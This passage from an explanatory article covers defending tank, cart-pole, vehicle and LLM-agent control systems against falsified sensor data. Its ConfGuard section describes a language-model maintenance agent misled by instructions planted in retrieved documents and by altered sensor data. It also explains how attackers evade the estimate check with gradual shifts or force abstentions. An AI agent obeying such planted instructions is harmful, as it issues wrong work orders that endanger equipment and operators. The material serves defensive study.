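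2. The engineer works out the recoverable range, from which the fallback can still prevent an overflow. With the inlet fully open and the outlet shut, the tank gains five points during the two minutes the valve takes to close, so the recoverable range ends at 95%.
3. The engineer sets a lower trigger to allow for delay and error. If the monitor checks every 12 seconds, the level can rise another point between checks, and the gauge may read one point too low. The trigger must therefore be no higher than 93%, and 90% leaves some margin.
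4. While the level is below 90%, the monitor passes the learned controller's commands to the valve. At 90%, the fallback takes over and closes the inlet.
5. The learned controller gets control back only after the level has fallen well below the trigger, perhaps to 80%, so that the two controllers do not keep swapping.

According to the paper, a common error is confusing the safe range with the recoverable range. When the tank is 97% full and the inlet is fully open, the tank has not overflowed, but it is too late to prevent an overflow. The fallback also needs more control over the plant than the learned controller has, or it may be unable to undo what the learned controller did.

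Simplex is attractive mainly because nobody has to prove anything about the neural network. But its guarantee assumes a true level reading, since verification proved only that the fallback acts correctly on the true level. With the gauge frozen, the monitor receives a reading of 55% until the tank overflows, so it never hands over control. If some other test forces the switch, a fallback that also aims for 60% receives the same reading and opens the inlet, just as the learned controller did.

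The fallback therefore needs either a separate sensor or an action that requires no level reading. A float switch at 90%, wired directly to the inlet valve, provides both. It would close the valve 35 minutes after the gauge froze. Buncefield had a similar switch that did not work, so operators have to test the float switch and confirm afterwards that it is back in service.

When attackers can make a safe state and a dangerous one produce identical readings, the monitor's rule for handling that ambiguity determines the outcome. The paper compared several rules in a simulated radio network, where a load of 1 marks the edge of the safe range.

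| Monitor's rule | Highest load | Fallback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one possible state, which the attacker can influence | 52.9 | Never |
| Use an ordinary least-squares estimate | 0.770 | Step 14 |
| Switch if any possible state is past the trigger | 0.580 | Step 13 |
| Switch when the readings are ambiguous | 0.228 | Step 5 |

The least-squares monitor kept the load within the safe range in this attack, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in another. Checking every possible state does guarantee this when the readings contain no noise, and it interrupted the learned controller eight steps later than the most cautious rule did. This check must also allow for the time it takes to collect readings. A version that ignored this delay interrupted the controller at step 18, two steps after the load had left the safe range.

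### Balancing a pole with false readings

A controller has minutes to respond when it runs a tank, but a pole balanced on a cart can fall within seconds. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (Andersson and Dán, 2026) simulated a cart that keeps a pole upright by moving left and right. A wheel encoder measured the cart's position and speed, a camera measured its position and the pole's angle, and an inertial sensor measured the cart's acceleration and how fast the pole was turning. Software combined these readings into one estimate of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning rate.

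Their method, LASE-AD, tries to identify the false sensor and carry on without it:

1. A CUSUM detector checks each of the four estimated quantities and raises an alert if one looks wrong.
2. A map of which sensors contribute to which quantities turns the alerts into a probability that each sensor is under attack. Alerts on both position and speed point to the encoder, for example, because it contributes to both.
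3. The method stops using a sensor it considers compromised and recalculates the recent estimates without it, from a stored record.
4. If it is unsure about a sensor, it can push the cart in whichever way best separates the two explanations, provided the pole would stay safe under both.

The study assumed a false alarm rate of up to 5% and a miss rate of 30%, so an alert is about 14 times as likely when a sensor is under attack as when it isn't. If a quantity depends on one sensor with a 1% chance of being under attack, one alert raises that chance to 12%, a second to 66% and a third to 97%, assuming the alerts are independent. CUSUM alerts tend to come in runs rather than independently, and the method's model allows for this.

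Andersson and Dán compared LASE-AD with five alternatives. One had no defence, and three were versions of the Kalman filter that give less weight to suspicious readings. The last ignored every sensor after an alarm and relied on prediction alone. It was given the exact time the attack ended, which is an unrealistic advantage.

Each simulation lasted ten seconds, and a run failed if the pole tipped past 90 degrees. No method failed without an attack. When the attack added a constant to the encoder's readings for half a second, some of the alternatives also avoided failure. In the longer attacks, each of the five alternatives failed in all 50 runs, while LASE-AD failed much less often.

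Prediction failed here because an upright pole is unstable. A small error in its estimated angle leads to a wrong push, which makes the next error larger. In the tank, flow errors add up without amplifying each other, and the controller can rely on prediction for hours. Dropping only the false sensor kept the pole upright more often because the remaining sensors kept correcting the estimate, though their noisier readings made control less accurate.

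Probing helped most when the attack involved several sensors. In one test, an attack on the encoder ended while an attack on the inertial sensor continued, and the version with probing was quicker to stop treating the encoder as compromised. This method of probing needs a system in which the effect of a push depends on the current state. In the tank, an extra litre raises the level by the same amount whatever the starting level, so probing could not expose a constant bias. It could still reveal a frozen gauge, as watermarking does.

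The controller in this study used a fixed formula derived from the equations of the cart and pole. It received the combined estimate, so it had the same number of inputs whichever sensors were in use. A learned controller that takes raw readings would not have this advantage. The results come only from simulation, with attacks that added constant values and could not alter the commands.

### Braking for obstacles that do not exist

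Responding immediately to an alarm can cause an accident if the alarm comes from false data. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) describes a simulated car that uses LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network detected obstacles, and two simple rule-based controllers handled emergency braking and following distance. The researchers altered the network's output to imitate known attacks.

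A false obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. The car never hit anything in these runs, but braking hard for no visible reason risks a collision from behind. Hiding a real vehicle was worse. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the detections for more than 0.4 seconds, the car hit it in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

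The team then added three safeguards that changed only the controllers.

| Safeguard | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| Brake hard only if an obstacle appears in three frames in a row | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
| Limit how quickly braking can change | 41.2% less jerk (sudden change in acceleration) |
| Slow down when detections become unstable | Collisions with a hidden vehicle fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs, and journeys took 6.8% longer |

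The three-frame rule suited these attacks because 72.6% of the false obstacles that triggered braking lasted less than 0.3 seconds. An attacker could defeat it by keeping the false obstacle in place a little longer. The rule also delays braking for real obstacles. At ten frames a second, waiting for two more frames takes 0.2 seconds. That delay would not matter in the tank, but a car at 30 metres a second travels six metres in that time.

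These figures are best treated as rough. The paper reports that the emergency brake acted in 6.1% of normal runs. It was supposed to act only when a collision was less than 1.2 seconds away, yet the shortest time reported for those runs was 1.6 seconds. The paper also cites an article on single-photon LiDAR as its source for the standard braking rule. It is still plausible, as the paper finds, that a controller designed for brief, unrelated sensor errors can behave badly when errors persist.

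### Checking a maintenance agent against physics

Many systems pass the decision to a person when there is doubt. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) tested this with a maintenance agent built on a large language model. A separate model estimates from sensor data how many operating cycles a machine has left. The agent reads that estimate, looks up procedures and issues a work order. An attacker can mislead the agent by altering the sensor data or by planting instructions in a document it retrieves.

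ConfGuard checks each estimate of a machine's remaining life before the agent receives it. Remaining life cannot rise, and it should fall by no more than one cycle per cycle of use. Suppose ConfGuard accepted estimates of 74, 72 and 73 cycles over the previous three cycles. Subtracting the cycles used since each estimate gives 71, 70 and 72, with a median of 71. A new estimate of 68 is close enough to that median to accept, but ConfGuard sends an estimate of 10 to a person. The version used in the main tests compares each estimate with the last 30 accepted ones and tolerates a gap of about 20 cycles.

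A validator then checks the agent's decision. It adds a margin of about 28 cycles either side of the estimate and uses a fixed rule to decide whether the resulting range requires immediate maintenance, an inspection or no action. An estimate of 70 gives a range of 42 to 98 cycles, for which the rule requires an inspection. If the agent reports that estimate correctly but a planted bulletin leads it to order immediate maintenance, the validator rejects the order. The agent gets one more attempt before the case goes to a person.

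The printed rule seems to contain an error. It triggers immediate maintenance only when the top of the range is below 25 cycles, but with a margin of 28 cycles, the top can be that low only if the estimate is negative. The paper's calculation of how quickly an attack succeeds uses the bottom of the range, so the experiments probably did too.

The main tests used simulated jet-engine data and Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The table shows how often each attack led to the wrong decision the attacker intended or to a harmful one.

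| Defence | Planted text | Altered sensor data | Normal decisions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt only | 29% | 54% | None |
| Estimate check only | 26% | 8% | 8% |
| Validator only | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 12% | 8% |

Used alone, the validator made the sensor attack more successful because it applied a sound rule to false data. A Simplex fallback fails with a frozen gauge for the same reason. Without the validator, the agent hedged in 102 of 300 attacked cases by ordering an inspection, which happened to be safe. The validator rejected those inspections and pushed the agent towards the maintenance that the false data indicated.

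Arunkumar and colleagues point out that the 0% attack success rate for planted text follows from the design, because the validator rejects exactly what the study counts as a successful attack. The validator does not protect other details of the work order, such as part numbers.

An attacker who knew the thresholds could alter a single estimate to trigger needless maintenance in 4.6% of healthy cases under the estimate check, compared with 50.4% under a statistical anomaly detector. Moving the estimate gradually raised the estimate check's rate to 63.8%, because each accepted value shifted the reference for the next. Updating the reference only at an inspection every 25 cycles lowered that rate to 48.0%.

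### Forced abstention

When ConfGuard abstains, it stops the agent from acting and sends the case to a person. An attacker can exploit this by deliberately making readings look suspicious, which is called forced abstention. In the tests, this attack sent 96.1% of decisions to people. The agent took no wrong actions, but it also did almost no useful work.

Arunkumar and colleagues assume that each review takes a maintenance planner 30 minutes and costs $45. At 100 decisions a day, the normal review rate of 8% requires four hours of work. Under attack, reviews require 48 hours of work a day, enough to occupy six people full time. A genuine fault could easily go unnoticed among that many reviews.

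They suggest, but do not test, treating an unusually high rate of abstention across many machines as a sign of attack and limiting how many cases each machine can send for review. But recognising the attack would not restore the agent's service, and a limit does not settle what should happen to the cases above it.

An attacker can also exploit any automatic response. If every alarm closes the tank's inlet, an attacker can cut off the water just by triggering alarms. Ordinary false alarms would do the same damage more slowly. Alarms that are easier to trigger should therefore have milder, more reversible responses.

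### What CISA and its partners ask for

The December 2025 guidance covers critical infrastructure in general, but its advice on data, oversight and failsafes is directly relevant to false readings. CISA and its partners ask operators to control who can view or change the data that trains their models, and to include AI systems in a data integrity programme. They also warn that collecting operational data in one place helps attackers plan more precise damage. A replay attack, for example, needs recorded operational data of this kind.

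The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They also note that false alarms distract operators and can cause further mistakes. In their worked example of a maintenance system, false alarms must be rare and come with enough context for staff to act on them.

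Human approval works for the tank, where an operator has several minutes to decide, but the controller updates its push on the cart every five milliseconds, too quickly for anyone to approve each one. For fast systems, people have to approve the automatic response in advance.

The guidance calls for mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control after a failure. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the document's final section stresses human decisions, failsafes and anomaly detection. Returning to traditional automation would not protect the tank if the older controller also read the frozen gauge, so an operator who follows this advice also needs to check which sensors the fallback uses.

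### An order of checks for the tank

The table applies these responses to the gauge that froze at 55%, in order from the least to the most demanding check. The limits are illustrative. The gauge reports once a second in steps of 0.1 percentage points, and times are measured from the moment it froze.

| Check | When it detects the freeze | What the alarm permits |
|---|---|---|
| Range and timestamp | Never, because 55% is valid and the timestamps are current | Hold the last value for up to 12 seconds, then treat the gauge as failed |
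| Repeated values (60 in a row) | 1 minute | Mark the reading as suspect and stop the controller opening the inlet further |
| Water balance (a gap of two points) | 2 minutes | Replace the reading with a prediction and call a technician |
| Shape of the noise | Within 15 minutes | Request an inspection, but leave the valve alone |
| Second level sensor of a different type | 2 minutes | Drop the gauge if the second sensor agrees with the water balance |
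| Small deliberate change to the inflow | About 3 minutes after the change | Switch to a fallback that does not use the gauge |
| Technician measures the level by hand | About 20 minutes | Repair the gauge, continue manually or shut down |

The checks on range, repeated values, water balance and noise need only software and the existing flow meters. A second sensor costs money to buy and maintain, a deliberate change disturbs the process, and a manual measurement takes staff time. The float switch at 90% works independently of all of these and may close the inlet without confirmation, because at that level waiting is more dangerous than a false alarm.

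In this example, the repeated-value alarm sounds when the true level is 56%. It permits only a mild response because a steady tank can also produce repeated readings. A minute later, the water balance shows that the level should have risen by two points. The monitor recalculates the level from before the freeze and sends the controller an estimate of 57%. The controller then reduces the inflow as the tank approaches 60%. By the time the technician arrives, flow-meter errors have added less than one point of error to the estimate.

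If nobody measures the tank for an hour, the prediction could be off by about 2.4 points. The fallback can then close the inlet, but the outlet would empty the tank in roughly 30 minutes, so the operator first has to warn the water users or arrange another supply.

The water balance is the only software check likely to catch a replayed reading. If the attacker also falsified the flow meter readings, the tank would depend on the second sensor, the float switch and the technician.

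The controller should not go back to using the gauge as soon as the reading starts moving again, because the gauge may stick again, as Buncefield's did. It is safer to require a manual measurement and an hour of agreement between the gauge and the water balance. Before the learned controller takes over again, the software should also clear any error the controller accumulated during the freeze. Otherwise, the controller may open the inlet to correct a shortage that never existed.
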